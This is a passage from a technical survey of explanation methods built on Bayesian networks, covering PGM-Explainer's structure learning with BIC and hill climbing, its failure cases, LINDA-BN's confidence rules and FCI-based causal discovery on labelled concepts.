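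$$n\,I(T;\mathrm{Pa}(T)) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,(2^k-1).$$

In the toy model with $p = 0.2$, A, B and C together determine T, so their mutual information with T is the whole of T's entropy, 0.5417 in natural units. With 1,000 rows the gain is 541.7 minus seven extra parameters at 3.45 each, or 517.5. Doing the same for other sets of parents gives these expected gains:

| Parents of T | Parameters for T | 20 rows | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
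|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 403.9 |
| A and B, or A and C | 4 | 4.7 | 39.3 | 451.3 |
| A, B and C | 8 | 0.3 | 38.1 | 517.5 |

With 1,000 rows, the correct set has clearly the best score. With 100 rows, A and B tie with A and C for the best score. The finished network would then contain only one of two inputs that matter equally, and which one would depend on chance differences in the table. It would also be misleading about how the remaining input works. If the network keeps B, it shows that perturbing B flips the prediction 20% of the time when A is left alone, but not that C determines when this happens. With 20 rows, both B and C are left out. A software library from aimclub that does learn a Bayesian network draws 20 samples by default.

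The three-parent network starts to score higher than the two-parent one at about 120 rows, but the pairwise test needs about 340 rows to find B reliably. Variable selection is therefore the limiting step in this example. Many tables contain enough evidence for the three-parent network to score higher, but the pairwise test excludes B or C before the networks are scored.

Each additional binary parent doubles the number of parameters for T, and therefore the penalty. The improvement in fit is limited, because parents can't remove more uncertainty than T has, which for a binary variable is at most $\log 2$ per row. With 1,000 rows, the fit can improve by at most 693. Eight binary parents would add 255 parameters and increase the penalty by 881, so the best-scoring network can never give T eight parents, even if the prediction depends on all eight. With 100 rows, even five parents are too many.

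Node classification is even more restrictive. With four values per variable, a target with four parents needs 765 more parameters than a target with none. Vu and Thai used 800 queries for four of their six synthetic data sets. At that sample size, the penalty for the extra parameters is about 2,557, but the fit can improve by at most 1,109. Two of those data sets contain house-shaped motifs, in which every node has four companions. In the best-scoring network, the four companions can't all be parents of the target, but some can still be in its Markov blanket as children or as other parents of its children.

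### Consistency and equivalent structures

Vu and Thai chose the BIC score because it is consistent. If the distribution has a perfect map, then with probability approaching one as $n$ grows, that map has the highest score and every graph with different independences scores strictly lower. Leaving out a necessary arrow worsens the fit by an amount proportional to $n$. This loss eventually exceeds any reduction in the penalty from having fewer parameters, because the penalty grows only with $\log n$. Adding a superfluous arrow barely improves the fit, and the extra parameters increase the penalty. In the 1,000-row table, making D a fourth parent of T would add eight parameters and lower the expected score by 27.6.

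Although BIC is consistent, it can't determine the direction of every arrow. Two graphs are equivalent if they imply the same independences, and equivalent graphs get the same BIC score on any dataset. The simplest example is A → T and T → A. The full toy model doesn't have this ambiguity, because its three independent inputs have arrows into T that form colliders, and reversing any of these arrows would change the independences. When the table is so small that only A remains, the score can't distinguish a network in which A influences the prediction from one in which the prediction influences A.

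Small tables also produce arrows by chance. In graph classification, where any arrow between two inputs is wrong, adding an arrow between a given pair of binary inputs still improves the BIC score in about 0.9% of 1,000-row tables and 3% of 100-row tables. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so we should expect one or two false arrows with 1,000 rows and about six with 100.

### Hill climbing

An exhaustive search would find the best-scoring network but takes too long unless there are very few variables, so Vu and Thai use hill climbing. The algorithm starts from some graph, often one without arrows, and tries every addition, deletion or reversal of a single arrow that doesn't create a cycle. It makes the change that raises the score most and repeats until no change raises it. Vu and Thai observed that hill climbing found good local optima in much less time, but a reviewer of their paper objected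 that they had not analysed or compared running times. The explainer in *CLGT* (2023), a model that predicts students' performance in collaborative learning, also uses pairwise tests followed by hill climbing with the BIC score.

On the 1,000-row toy table, the algorithm can add A → T for a gain of 403.9, then B → T for another 47.4 and C → T for 66.2, which gives the correct network. But T → A has the same score as A → T, so the algorithm may start with that instead. Once the flip is known, B and C help to predict whether A was perturbed, because a flip without both of them must have come from A. The best next steps are then to add B → A and C → A. After the algorithm also connects B and C with T, it stops at a score of 507.1 or less because no single change improves on it, although the correct network scores 517.5. The blanket of T is still A, B and C, but the network now has arrows from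 B and C into A, even though the explainer perturbed A independently of them.

The search can avoid this trap by restarting from several random graphs or by also accepting changes that leave the score equal. Margaritis and Thrun found similar errors when they tried to recover known networks of 25 variables from sampled data. Hill climbing reproduced the probabilities slightly better than their own Grow-Shrink-based method but got many more edges wrong, with error rates above 100% in some cases. Wrong edges matter more in an explanation than in a forecast because the reader of an explanation looks at the arrows.

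### Forbidding the target to have children

PGM-Explainer can also impose the no-child constraint, which forbids arrows out of the target. Vu and Thai give an example from one of their synthetic graphs, where the target is a node called C in a five-node motif (unrelated to input C of the toy model). Without the constraint, the learned network factorises as

$$P(B)\,P(C\mid B)\,P(D\mid B)\,P(E\mid D)\,P(A\mid C,E).$$

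The blanket of C is A, B and E. Nothing connects C directly with E, which belongs to the blanket only because both are parents of A. A reader who doesn't know about colliders would probably overlook it. With the constraint the network becomes

$$P(B)\,P(D\mid B)\,P(E\mid D)\,P(A\mid B,E)\,P(C\mid A,B,E).$$

Now the blanket is the set of C's parents, and one table gives the probability of C for each combination of their values. The new network needs two more arrows, because reversing C → A alone would imply independences that don't hold in the data. If each variable takes four values, the number of free parameters also rises from 87 to 267.

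To obtain such a network, PGM-Explainer changes the learning step:

1. Leave out the target and learn the best-scoring network over the other selected variables.
2. Start with all of these variables as parents of the target. Remove any that is independent of the target given the remaining ones, and repeat until none can be removed.
3. Put the target back, with an arrow from each remaining parent.

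In the 1,000-row toy table, the first step should find no arrows between the inputs. The second step keeps B because, in the roughly 160 rows where the explainer perturbed C but not A, the prediction flips exactly when B is perturbed. The target isn't part of the graph during hill climbing, so the algorithm can't repeat the error that began with T → A.

The second step is the shrinking phase of Grow-Shrink, so it uses the conditional tests that the selection stage avoided. With four candidate parents that each take four values, testing one given the other three splits the table into 64 parts, or about 12 rows per part in a table of 800. The cap $M$ on the number of candidates limits this splitting.

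Vu and Thai's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this procedure recovers the right structure. A perfect map must exist, and the target must have no children in it. If arrows from the target's true parents to the target are then added to the best-scoring network over the other variables, the result is equivalent to the perfect map with probability one as the number of rows goes to infinity.

The proof splits the likelihood into one part per variable. Both networks give the target the same parents, so its part is the same in both, and any difference must come from the other variables. If the network over those variables encoded a false independence, its fit would be worse than the perfect map's by an amount proportional to $n$. If it left out a true one, it would fit equally well but have more parameters. Either way, the corresponding part of the perfect map would score higher, which contradicts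 the assumption that the learned network scored best.

Theorem 3 assumes that the target's true parents are known and that the search finds the best-scoring network. In practice, the program has to find the parents, which is the difficult part, using tests that can fail, and its hill climbing may stop at a local optimum. The theorem also adds little in graph classification, where the inputs are already known to be independent. If the target has children in the perfect map, Vu and Thai claim only that the learned network implies no false independences and that the target's parents in that network are its true Markov blanket.

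### An exclusive-or hides both inputs

All three theorems assume a perfect map. The exclusive-or, where the prediction flips if the explainer perturbs exactly one of B and C, has none at $p = 0.5$. Such a response might come from a model that checks whether two nodes match. If the explainer perturbs each input with probability $p$, the prediction flips with probability $1-p$ when B is perturbed and $p$ when it isn't. The difference is $1-2p$:

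| $p$ | Flip if B perturbed | Flip if B left alone | Chi-square for B, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 265 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At $p = 0.5$ the pairwise tests show no dependence except by chance, and more rows don't help. Grow-Shrink fails too, because it starts with an empty set, and neither input depends on the prediction until the other is known. The correct graph, in which B and C are both parents of T, has a BIC score about 683 points higher than the graph without arrows in 1,000 rows. But hill climbing from the graph without arrows never reaches it, because adding either arrow alone lowers the score by 3.45.

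At $p = 0.2$ the same model does have a perfect map, with arrows from B and C into T, and the tests find both inputs easily. So whether the assumption holds depends on how the explainer samples as well as on the explained model. Lv and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary model's behaviour has a perfect map if the variables stand for single features instead of whole nodes. An exclusive-or of two features is a counterexample if the explainer perturbs each with probability one half. The public versions of PGM-Explainer also perturb nodes with probability one half, which is the worst possible setting for this kind of model. An explainer could guard against this problem by running the tests at two different values of $p$.

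### Nodes whose predictions flip together

In the second failure, the table contains plenty of dependence but doesn't show where it comes from. This can happen in the earlier example of three nodes in a row, u – v – w, with w as the target. The predictions for all three nodes change exactly when the explainer perturbs v.

Once v's variable is known, u's adds nothing about w, which is the result we want. But node u's prediction changes exactly when v is perturbed, so v's variable also adds nothing once u's is known. The blanket of w can therefore be either v alone or u alone. Margaritis and Thrun mention that the minimal blanket isn't unique when two variables are equal, and they assume such cases don't occur.

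No perfect map exists here. An arrow would be wrong between u and w, because v separates them, and between v and w, because u separates them. But with neither arrow, w would be independent of both u and v, which is false.

The pairwise tests keep both u and v, so the error arises in a later step. In the no-child procedure, the shrinking step removes whichever of the two it tests first, so the result depends on the order in which the program stores the nodes. The explanation correctly names v if u is tested first, but otherwise it names u, although perturbing u never changes any prediction. Without the no-child constraint, the BIC score may favour v. The two bits of v always agree, so its variable takes only two of the four possible values, and w needs a smaller probability table if the software counts only the values that occur in the data.

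If two predictions disagree in only two or three of 800 rows, there is still too little evidence for the tests to separate the nodes, and the order of testing can again determine which node appears in the explanation.

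## Reading the finished network

Once the explanation network has its arrows and probability tables, a user can ask for the probability of any variable given the values of any others. Suppose the explainer has recovered the correct network for the toy model, in which perturbing A flips the prediction and so does perturbing B and C together. The explainer perturbs each input with probability 0.2. A user could then ask:

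| What the user knows | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Did the prediction flip? | 0.232 |
| B perturbed | Did the prediction flip? | 0.36 |
| B and C perturbed | Did the prediction flip? | 1 |
| Prediction flipped | Was A perturbed? | 0.86 |
| Prediction flipped | Was B perturbed? | 0.31 |
| Prediction flipped, A perturbed | Was B perturbed? | 0.20 |
| Prediction flipped, B perturbed | Was C perturbed? | 0.56 |

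The first three questions go from the inputs to the prediction, while the others go from the prediction back to the inputs and need Bayes' rule. The explainer perturbs A in 20% of queries, and the prediction flips in all of them. The prediction flips in 23.2% of queries overall, so A was perturbed in 0.2/0.232, or 86%, of the flips.

A flip raises the probability that B was perturbed from 0.20 to 0.31, because B may have contributed. If the user then learns that the explainer perturbed A, the probability for B returns to 0.20, because perturbing A is enough to cause the flip. This is called explaining away. If the user learns that the explainer did not perturb A, the probability for B rises to 1, because only B and C together could have caused the flip.

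Given a flip, learning that the explainer perturbed B raises the probability that it also perturbed C from 0.31 to 0.56, because B and C cause a flip together. A and B are alternative causes, so evidence for one counts against the other.

Additive scores don't show this difference. If we average over every order in which the explainer could perturb the four inputs, the Shapley scores for the flip are 2/3 for A, 1/6 each for B and C, and 0 for D. These scores rank the inputs correctly, but a score of 1/6 for B would also fit a model in which B always contributes a little on its own. In the toy model, perturbing B has no effect by itself but causes the flip when C is perturbed too.

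Most of the answers in the table depend on how often the explainer perturbs each input. If it perturbs each one with probability one half, A accounts for 80% of flips instead of 86%. An answer about the prediction doesn't depend on this rate if what the user knows determines whether the prediction flips. If the user knows that the explainer perturbed B and C, the prediction flips with probability 1 whatever the rate is. The values of T's three parents always determine whether the prediction flips, so the eight rows of T's probability table are the safest numbers to read.

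These rows can also reveal a missing input. If the search kept B but dropped C, the row for "A left alone, B perturbed" would have a flip probability of about 0.2 instead of 0 or 1. In graph classification with mean replacement and a deterministic model, a probability between 0 and 1 is a sign that the network lacks at least one relevant input.

### From 47.2% to 65.8%

Vu and Thai illustrate such a query with node E in a five-node motif (the letters are unrelated to those in the toy model). When nothing is known about E's neighbours, their network gives a probability of 47.2% that the GNN predicts E's original role. Given the state of node A, the probability rises to 65.8%. An additive method would give A one score, regardless of the other nodes. With the network, the user can also query the probability when B and C are known. This is useful here because Vu and Thai designed the motif so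 that any one of A, B and C gives little information about E's role, but all three together determine it.

The increase of 18.6 percentage points may not all be A's effect on the prediction, because in node classification A's variable also records whether A's own prediction changed. In the earlier example of three nodes in a row, u – v – w, all three predictions change exactly when the explainer perturbs v. If it does so 20% of the time, w keeps its prediction with probability 80%. Once the user learns that u kept its prediction, that probability rises to 100%, although u's features have no effect on w. To isolate A's effect, a user would have to compare the queries that perturbed A with those that didn't, ignoring whether A's prediction changed.

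### What an arrow means

The explainer randomizes each perturbation, as an experimenter might randomly assign patients to a treatment, so no outside factor can make the perturbation of B and the flip of the prediction vary together, except by chance. In the toy model, the prediction flips with probability 0.36 when the explainer perturbs B and 0.20 when it doesn't. We can therefore read the difference of 0.16 as the average causal effect of perturbing B on the model's output.

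The network can still be read causally even if it leaves out C. The explainer draws C independently of B, so leaving out C averages over it without biasing the estimated effect of B. In non-randomised data, an omitted variable that affected both B and the prediction could create the whole association between them. The effect does depend on the replacement value. Replacing an account's ratings with the mean may change a prediction that would stay the same if they were replaced with zeros.

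Only arrows from inputs to the prediction can be read causally, and they describe causes only within the explained model. An arrow between two inputs is not evidence of a causal relationship in the world. *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for Bayesian networks used as classifiers. The influences its method extracts are causal with respect to the classifier, and any bias in the classifier's training data carries over into them.

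The direction of an arrow may also be arbitrary. In the example that Vu and Thai use for the no-child constraint, the target is a node called C, and the network without the constraint has the arrows B → C, B → D, D → E, C → A and E → A. The two arrows into A form a collider, so their direction is fixed. The other three link C, B, D and E in a row, and they can run outward from any of these four nodes without changing the independences. Four different networks therefore get the same BIC score, and the arrow between B and the target can point either way.

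The constraint then turns C → A into A → C, but the new direction comes from the constraint, not the data. In node classification, where the target's variable can have children, a reader may be wrong to conclude from A → C that perturbing A changes the prediction for C.

### Explaining the explanation

Using a Bayesian network to explain a neural network may only replace one model that needs explaining with another. This objection is serious because researchers have been building tools to explain the inferences of Bayesian networks since at least 1989, according to the review in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025). Most of these tools were meant for networks that make predictions themselves, but some can also be applied to a network that explains another model.

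The EBI procedure of Yap, Tan and Pang, in *Explaining Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, has three steps:

1. Reverse every arrow that leaves the target, and recalculate the probability tables so that the joint distribution stays the same. All members of the target's blanket are now its parents.
2. Compress the target's probability table into a decision tree, which merges rows where some of the parents make no difference.
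3. Follow the branch that matches the current values, and report only the variables on it.

In the toy model, T has no children, so there is nothing to reverse. The tree first splits on whether the explainer perturbed A. If it did, the prediction flips regardless of B and C. If not, the tree splits on B, and then on C only if the explainer perturbed B. Four branches replace the eight rows, and the explanation of a particular flip can be as short as "the prediction flipped because A was perturbed".

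The first step is also useful for Vu and Thai's motif. To reverse C → A there, EBI would calculate

$$P(A\mid B,E)=\sum_{C}P(C\mid B)\,P(A\mid C,E), \qquad P(C\mid A,B,E)=\frac{P(C\mid B)\,P(A\mid C,E)}{P(A\mid B,E)}.$$

These are the two tables that the no-child constraint adds to the network. PGM-Explainer has to learn them from the perturbation data, whereas EBI would derive them from the smaller network without more data. A user could keep the simpler network and still see the target's Markov blanket as a set of parents, although reversing the arrow would not make it any more causal.

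Yap and colleagues tried EBI on a network that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. In one case, the value for odour was missing. EBI gave a foul odour as one reason the mushroom was poisonous, then explained that the network had inferred the odour from the colours of the spores and cap and the surface of the stalk. The researchers scored this explanation with a formula that measures how closely the values it cites reproduce the predicted probability. It got the maximum score of 1, but the formula doesn't measure whether people would understand the explanation.

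A second approach drops the probabilities and labels the inputs. In *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Albini, Rago and colleagues call a variable's influence critical if changing that variable alone is certain to change the outcome, and potential if it would do so only with the other variables set differently. For the toy model's original input, A is critical, B and C are potential, and D is neither. The labels don't show that B needs C, but if the user perturbs B and asks again, C becomes critical. Albini and colleagues describe the same kind of search in a university admissions example, where no single change can reverse the rejection of an applicant who meets none of the four criteria. Once prior work experience is added, meeting the required grade average becomes critical.

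Rago and colleagues later generalised this method. One of their versions labels a variable a supporter if changing its value would lower the probability of the current outcome, and an attacker if changing it would raise that probability. In their weather example, low air pressure supports a prediction of rain. Rain supports a prediction that nobody will play outside, and light wind attacks that prediction. LIME and SHAP would connect the weather readings directly to the outcome and leave out the rain. However, this version tests only one change at a time from the current input, so in the toy model it would list A as a supporter of the original prediction and omit B and C, even though the method is meant to reveal combinations. Rago and colleagues also assume that the parents of a variable act independently, and they leave classifiers based on Markov blankets to future work.

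In *Explainable AI using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout asks whether observing a variable could change the network's most probable conclusion. In his example, a conclusion has probability 0.48, so its opposite is more likely. Another variable has probability 0.6 of being in its default state, and observing that state raises the conclusion's probability to 0.6, making it the more likely one. The variable is therefore relevant even though the observation was the expected one.

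The best guess is MAP-independent of a variable if no observation of that variable could change it. In the toy model, the best guess is that the prediction stays the same. Learning B alone never changes this guess, because the probability of a flip reaches only 0.36, but learning A can, and so can learning B and C together. The test has to cover sets of variables, which makes it intractable for large networks, as Kwisthout proves. For an explanation network with three or four inputs, a program can check every case.

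These methods all shorten the answer to a question, but the user still has to choose the question. Moreira and colleagues instead use four rules to translate the fitted network into a degree of confidence in the prediction.

### How well people read Bayesian networks

People make mistakes with conditional probabilities even without a network. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (2013) reports that most people given a prior probability and a test result ignore the prior and mistake the test's true positive rate for the probability that the condition is present. Perturbing A in the toy model always flips the prediction, so a reader who made the same mistake would conclude that the explainer must have perturbed A whenever the prediction flipped, although it did not perturb A in 14% of flips.

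Nyberg and colleagues tested how well people understand small networks. They recruited participants online in the UK and started them on a tutorial, which 55 people did not get past because they answered too few questions correctly, ran out of time or dropped out. The remaining 124 answered questions about two networks, each with a few binary variables. One network represented a fictional skin condition that causes peeling. A genetic mutation can also cause peeling, which makes peeling a collider, and some questions required participants to see how knowing about the mutation changes what peeling implies about the condition.

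Some participants saw only a standard network display, and the others also got verbal explanations, coloured and animated ones, or both. All three kinds of help improved answers about how much an observation matters, which paths carry its influence, and how observations change each other's impact. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Unlike ordinary software, their interface also didn't let participants enter observations or inspect the probability tables. Users who can experiment might need less help than the participants who saw only the standard display.

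Most other evidence comes from people's opinions. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), 20 people from various professions compared several formats. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight, but participants raised questions seven times about what the arrows meant and how the pictures came about. Thirteen could draw no conclusion from a format called Table. With so few participants, only three of whom claimed basic knowledge of Bayesian networks, the votes are a weak guide to which format works best. The questions about the arrows are still worth taking seriously.

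*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, by Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, reports a larger study with 124 participants. It used the method of *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), which describes in words the paths along which evidence changes the target's probability. Participants reported better understanding and more trust when they saw these explanations. But people can feel that they understand a network and still misread it. The study's introduction also left out the concept of explaining away because it might be too difficult for the general public.

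The introductory quiz in that study is a bigger concern for explanation networks. In one question, the correct answer was that an arrow from smoking to lung cancer meant smoking "directly causes" the disease. That reading is reasonable for a network built from medical knowledge, but Babakov and colleagues note that arrows learned from data may show only dependence. Someone who had just passed the quiz would probably read an arrow in an explanation network as a cause too.

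### Whether a small network is enough

PGM-Explainer should reduce this burden in two ways. First, its networks are small. For the handwritten digits, Vu and Thai kept only nodes in the prediction's Markov blanket, which left two to four nodes per explanation, 3.08 on average. Second, with the no-child constraint, a user can look up the prediction's probability in a single table.

This is a good reply for graph classification. With three binary parents, the prediction's probability table has eight rows, which a decision tree can often shorten, and a user who only asks how perturbations affect the prediction never needs explaining away. But the graph then adds very little to a list of the relevant inputs, because the explainer perturbs inputs independently and the correct network is always a set of arrows from those inputs to the prediction. The advantage over additive scores is in the probability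 table.

The reply is much weaker for node classification. With three parents that each take four values, the target's table has 64 rows, and each row mixes what the explainer perturbed with how the neighbours' predictions responded. The constraint makes the blanket easier to see, but it also makes the table larger and leaves at least one arrow pointing in a direction the data didn't support. The participants in Nyberg and colleagues' study did better with help even on small binary networks, including one about everyday things such as a beach and sunscreen. A variable such as "the explainer perturbed node 17 and its prediction stayed the same" gives a reader much less context.

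Vu and Thai's user ratings don't show whether readers understand the networks, because the ten participants scored highlighted nodes on pictures of digits instead. Until someone tests the networks on readers, it is safer to put the rows of the target's conditional probability table into short sentences, and to state next to any diagram that its arrows describe the model's responses to perturbation.

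## Networks over feature values, concepts and hidden units

The variables in PGM-Explainer's networks record which nodes the explainer perturbed and which predictions changed. A doctor who wants to understand a diabetes prediction would rather see variables such as glucose and body mass index. Other methods therefore build the network from input feature values, human-labelled concepts, or features of the explained model's hidden layers. What an arrow means and what the reader has to assume depend on which of these the network uses.

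### Feature values near one data point

LINDA-BN, the method of Moreira and colleagues, explains a single prediction of a model whose input features lie between 0 and 1. It has five steps:

1. Draw 300 samples around the input $x$. Each feature gets a random value from the interval $[x_i-\epsilon,\ x_i+\epsilon]$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ by default.
2. Record the class that the explained model predicts for each sample.
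3. Divide the values of each feature into four bins at the quartiles.
4. Learn a Bayesian network over the features and the class, using hill climbing and the BIC score.
5. Show the whole network if it has at most ten variables, and otherwise only the Markov blanket of the class.

Suppose a model predicts diabetes whenever glucose exceeds 0.55 and uses no other feature. For a patient with a glucose of 0.50, the samples range from 0.40 to 0.60, so about a quarter of them exceed the threshold, and these fill the top bin. The network will connect glucose with the class, and its table will show a probability of diabetes close to 1 in the top bin and 0 in the other three. For a patient with a glucose of 0.30, no sample exceeds the threshold, so the class never changes and the samples contain no evidence that the model uses glucose.

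In LINDA-BN, an arrow between a feature and the class means that small changes to the feature's value can change the prediction. PGM-Explainer instead replaces the value with an uninformative one, however far that is from the original. LINDA-BN's small changes are less likely to produce inputs unlike the model's training data, but they can miss a feature that affects the prediction only when its value changes by more.

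LINDA-BN draws each feature independently, so, as in graph classification, an arrow between glucose and body mass index is not evidence of a link in real patients. The true graph has arrows only from features to the class, but reversing them may give a better BIC score. If three features with four bins each are parents of a two-valued class, they add 63 parameters and, with 300 samples, a BIC penalty of 180 points. If they are its children, they add only nine parameters and a penalty of 26 points. Moreira and colleagues suggest that a class with arrows into the features may indicate an uncertain prediction. This may be partly right, because the class has to change often before the data can support several arrows. But the direction of the arrows comes from the penalty and doesn't describe how the model works.

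### Four rules for trusting a prediction

Moreira and colleagues use the fitted network to judge how far to trust the prediction. They propose four rules:

- **Rule 1, high confidence:** the features have arrows into the class, and the network gives the predicted class a probability close to 1.
- **Rule 2, unreliable:** the class is independent of all the features. Moreira and colleagues consider such a prediction incorrect.
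- **Rule 3, contrast effect:** the network favours a different class from the one that the model predicted.
- **Rule 4, uncertainty:** the network favours the predicted class, but with a probability well below 1.

The idea is that an input far from the model's decision boundary will keep its class in nearly every sample, while an input close to the boundary will often change class. This is a sensible measure of stability, but a model can also be wrong about inputs far from its boundary. The rules also make little use of the network. The probability the network assigns to the predicted class is roughly the share of samples that kept that class, so a program could apply rules 3 and 4 by counting samples.

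Rules 1 and 2 depend on the arrows, and they conflict. Connecting one feature with the class adds three parameters, which lowers the score by 8.6 points. The fit improves by more than this only if the class changes in at least seven of the 300 samples, even when every change falls in the same bin of that feature. A prediction that stays the same in 294 or more samples should therefore have no arrows. It would then be incorrect under Rule 2, although it almost never changes.

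Moreira and colleagues almost never encountered rule 2 in practice. They show a breast cancer example in which six features have arrows into a class whose probability is practically 1. Six parents with four bins each would add 4,095 parameters, and with 300 samples the BIC penalty for these would outweigh any gain in fit. The software may have treated a class that never changes as having no free parameters, so that arrows into it added no penalty. Such arrows would carry no information about the model.

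### Do the rules catch errors?

Moreira and colleagues tested the rules on two public medical data sets, the Pima Indians diabetes data and the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data. The models they explained were small neural networks with 12 neurons per hidden layer. The diabetes model had five hidden layers and was 73.8% accurate, while the breast cancer model had four and was 98.4% accurate.

The results depend heavily on $\epsilon$. On the diabetes data, 92% of predictions fell under rule 1 when $\epsilon$ was very small, but almost 80% fell under rule 4 when it reached one half. Moreira and colleagues settled on 0.1 after comparing the results on both training and test data, so the test data are not entirely independent of the method. With this setting, the rules divided the test predictions as follows:

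| Test predictions | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: true positives | 76% | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| Diabetes: true negatives | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Diabetes: false positives | 57% | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Diabetes: false negatives | 86% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Breast cancer: true positives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Breast cancer: true negatives | 83% | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| Breast cancer: false positives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

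Moreira and colleagues conclude that rules 3 and 4 mostly coincide with errors, but the diabetes results support this only weakly. Rule 3 applied to a larger share of the true positives than of the false positives, and most false positives and most false negatives got the "high confidence" label.

To estimate how useful that label is, take 100 diabetes predictions, of which 74 are right, and assume that the right and wrong predictions are each split evenly between the two classes. Rules 3 and 4 would then flag about 18 predictions, of which seven or eight would be wrong. About 23% of the other 82 would be wrong, compared with 26% of all 100, so a flag is a useful warning but the lack of one provides little reassurance.

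Even this estimate is uncertain, because there were few errors to test. The percentages for the diabetes errors are all multiples of one seventh, so there may have been as few as seven false positives and seven false negatives. On the breast cancer test data, the rules flagged only correct predictions and missed every false positive. They did better on that model's training data, where rule 3 covered two thirds of the false negatives.

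Moreira and colleagues compare some of their networks with LIME and SHAP plots of the same predictions, but they don't compare the rules with the probability that the explained model assigns to its prediction. Where available, that probability is the obvious alternative to the rules and takes one query instead of 300. A user would want to know whether the rules help detect any errors that the probability doesn't.

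### Causal discovery on labelled concepts

Feature values make poor variables for an image model, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use concepts that people have labelled, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They put each image's labels and the model's prediction in one row of a table, then look for a causal graph that fits the table.

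This approach doesn't need to alter any images, but it loses the advantage of randomisation. Birds with a certain wing shape tend to have a certain tail shape, and both may correlate with something nobody labelled, such as the background. A concept can therefore be strongly associated with the prediction without affecting it.

Sani and colleagues deal with this by using an algorithm called FCI, which allows for unmeasured common causes. FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge whenever some set of other variables makes the pair independent. It then uses the pattern of removals to work out where arrowheads must go. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which stands for all the Bayesian networks, including those with unmeasured variables, that fit the independences it found. It has no probability tables, so a user can't query it as in the previous section.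 Sani and colleagues add one constraint, that the prediction $\hat Y$ can't cause any concept $Z$. This leaves three kinds of edge between a concept and the prediction:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat Y$ | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ | An unmeasured variable causes both, and the concept doesn't cause the prediction |
| $Z \circ\!\!\to \hat Y$ | The concept causes the prediction, or an unmeasured variable causes both, or both are true |

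A simulation shows how the algorithm can detect a missing concept. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images that could contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a rectangle. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label that the model had to predict. The probability of a positive label was 38% with neither shape, 88% with only a vertical bar, and 78% with only a circle. Circles and horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely. A neural network trained on these images was 81% accurate. Sani and colleagues then hid the information about circles and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the network's predictions.

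Rectangles were associated with the predictions because circles made both more likely. The evidence that rectangles don't cause the predictions comes from the horizontal bar. The horizontal bar is connected with the rectangle but becomes independent of the prediction once the vertical bar is known, provided the rectangle is not also known. This independence would not hold if horizontal bars affected rectangles and rectangles affected the prediction. The rectangle must therefore be a collider, with arrowheads pointing into it from both sides. The constraint puts another arrowhead at the prediction, so FCI drew a double-headed edge between the rectangle and the prediction, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction.

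Sani and colleagues next applied the method to a classifier that sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, with 86.6% accuracy on test images. They merged 312 yes-or-no attributes into 26 broader ones, because rare combinations would have left too little data for the independence tests. They also limited each test to four conditioning variables. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data to check how stable the graph was. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes. LIME and SHAP could highlight the wing but could not distinguish its shape from its pattern, since both occupy the same pixels.

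Their second classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The analysis used 120 images with pneumonia and 119 without, along with seven findings extracted from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resamples, three findings were stable causes or possible causes: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

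A simpler explanation is the way Sani and colleagues chose the images without pneumonia. They took them from images whose reports mentioned no findings, so all seven findings are absent from every one. Any finding common among the pneumonia images will then be associated with the prediction, provided the classifier does better than chance. FCI can represent this kind of selection in principle, but they left out the edge types needed for this. Comparison images with other lung diseases would have made a better test.

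Even without this problem, the edges FCI finds are reliable only if faithfulness holds (the condition that a perfect map requires) and there is enough data for the independence tests to be accurate. Sani and colleagues acknowledge having no ground truth for real classifiers. They suggest checking an edge by editing an image, for example by adding an effusion to an X-ray, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

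### Distilling a model into a graph of concepts

Sani and colleagues' graph describes a classifier across a whole data set. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from LINDA-BN's, also explains single predictions. It trains a second model to reproduce the explained model's score through labelled concepts, a process called distillation. The concepts and the score form a directed acyclic graph in which the score can't have children. The user has to supply this graph, which can come from experts or a causal discovery algorithm.

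DiConStruct first uses a neural network to estimate a value $u_k$ for each concept $k$ from the input. This value stands for everything about the concept that the other concepts don't account for. DiConStruct then works through the graph from parents to children and calculates the probability that each concept is present:

$$\hat c_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sigma^{-1}(u_k)+\sum_{j\in \mathrm{pa}(k)} w_{jk}\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat c_j)\Bigr).$$

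Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $b_k$ is a constant, and $w_{jk}$ is the strength of the arrow from concept $j$ to concept $k$. The formula for the explained model's score is the same but has no $u_k$, so the score depends only on the concepts. In a second version, the strengths vary with the $u$ values and with the explained model's actual score.

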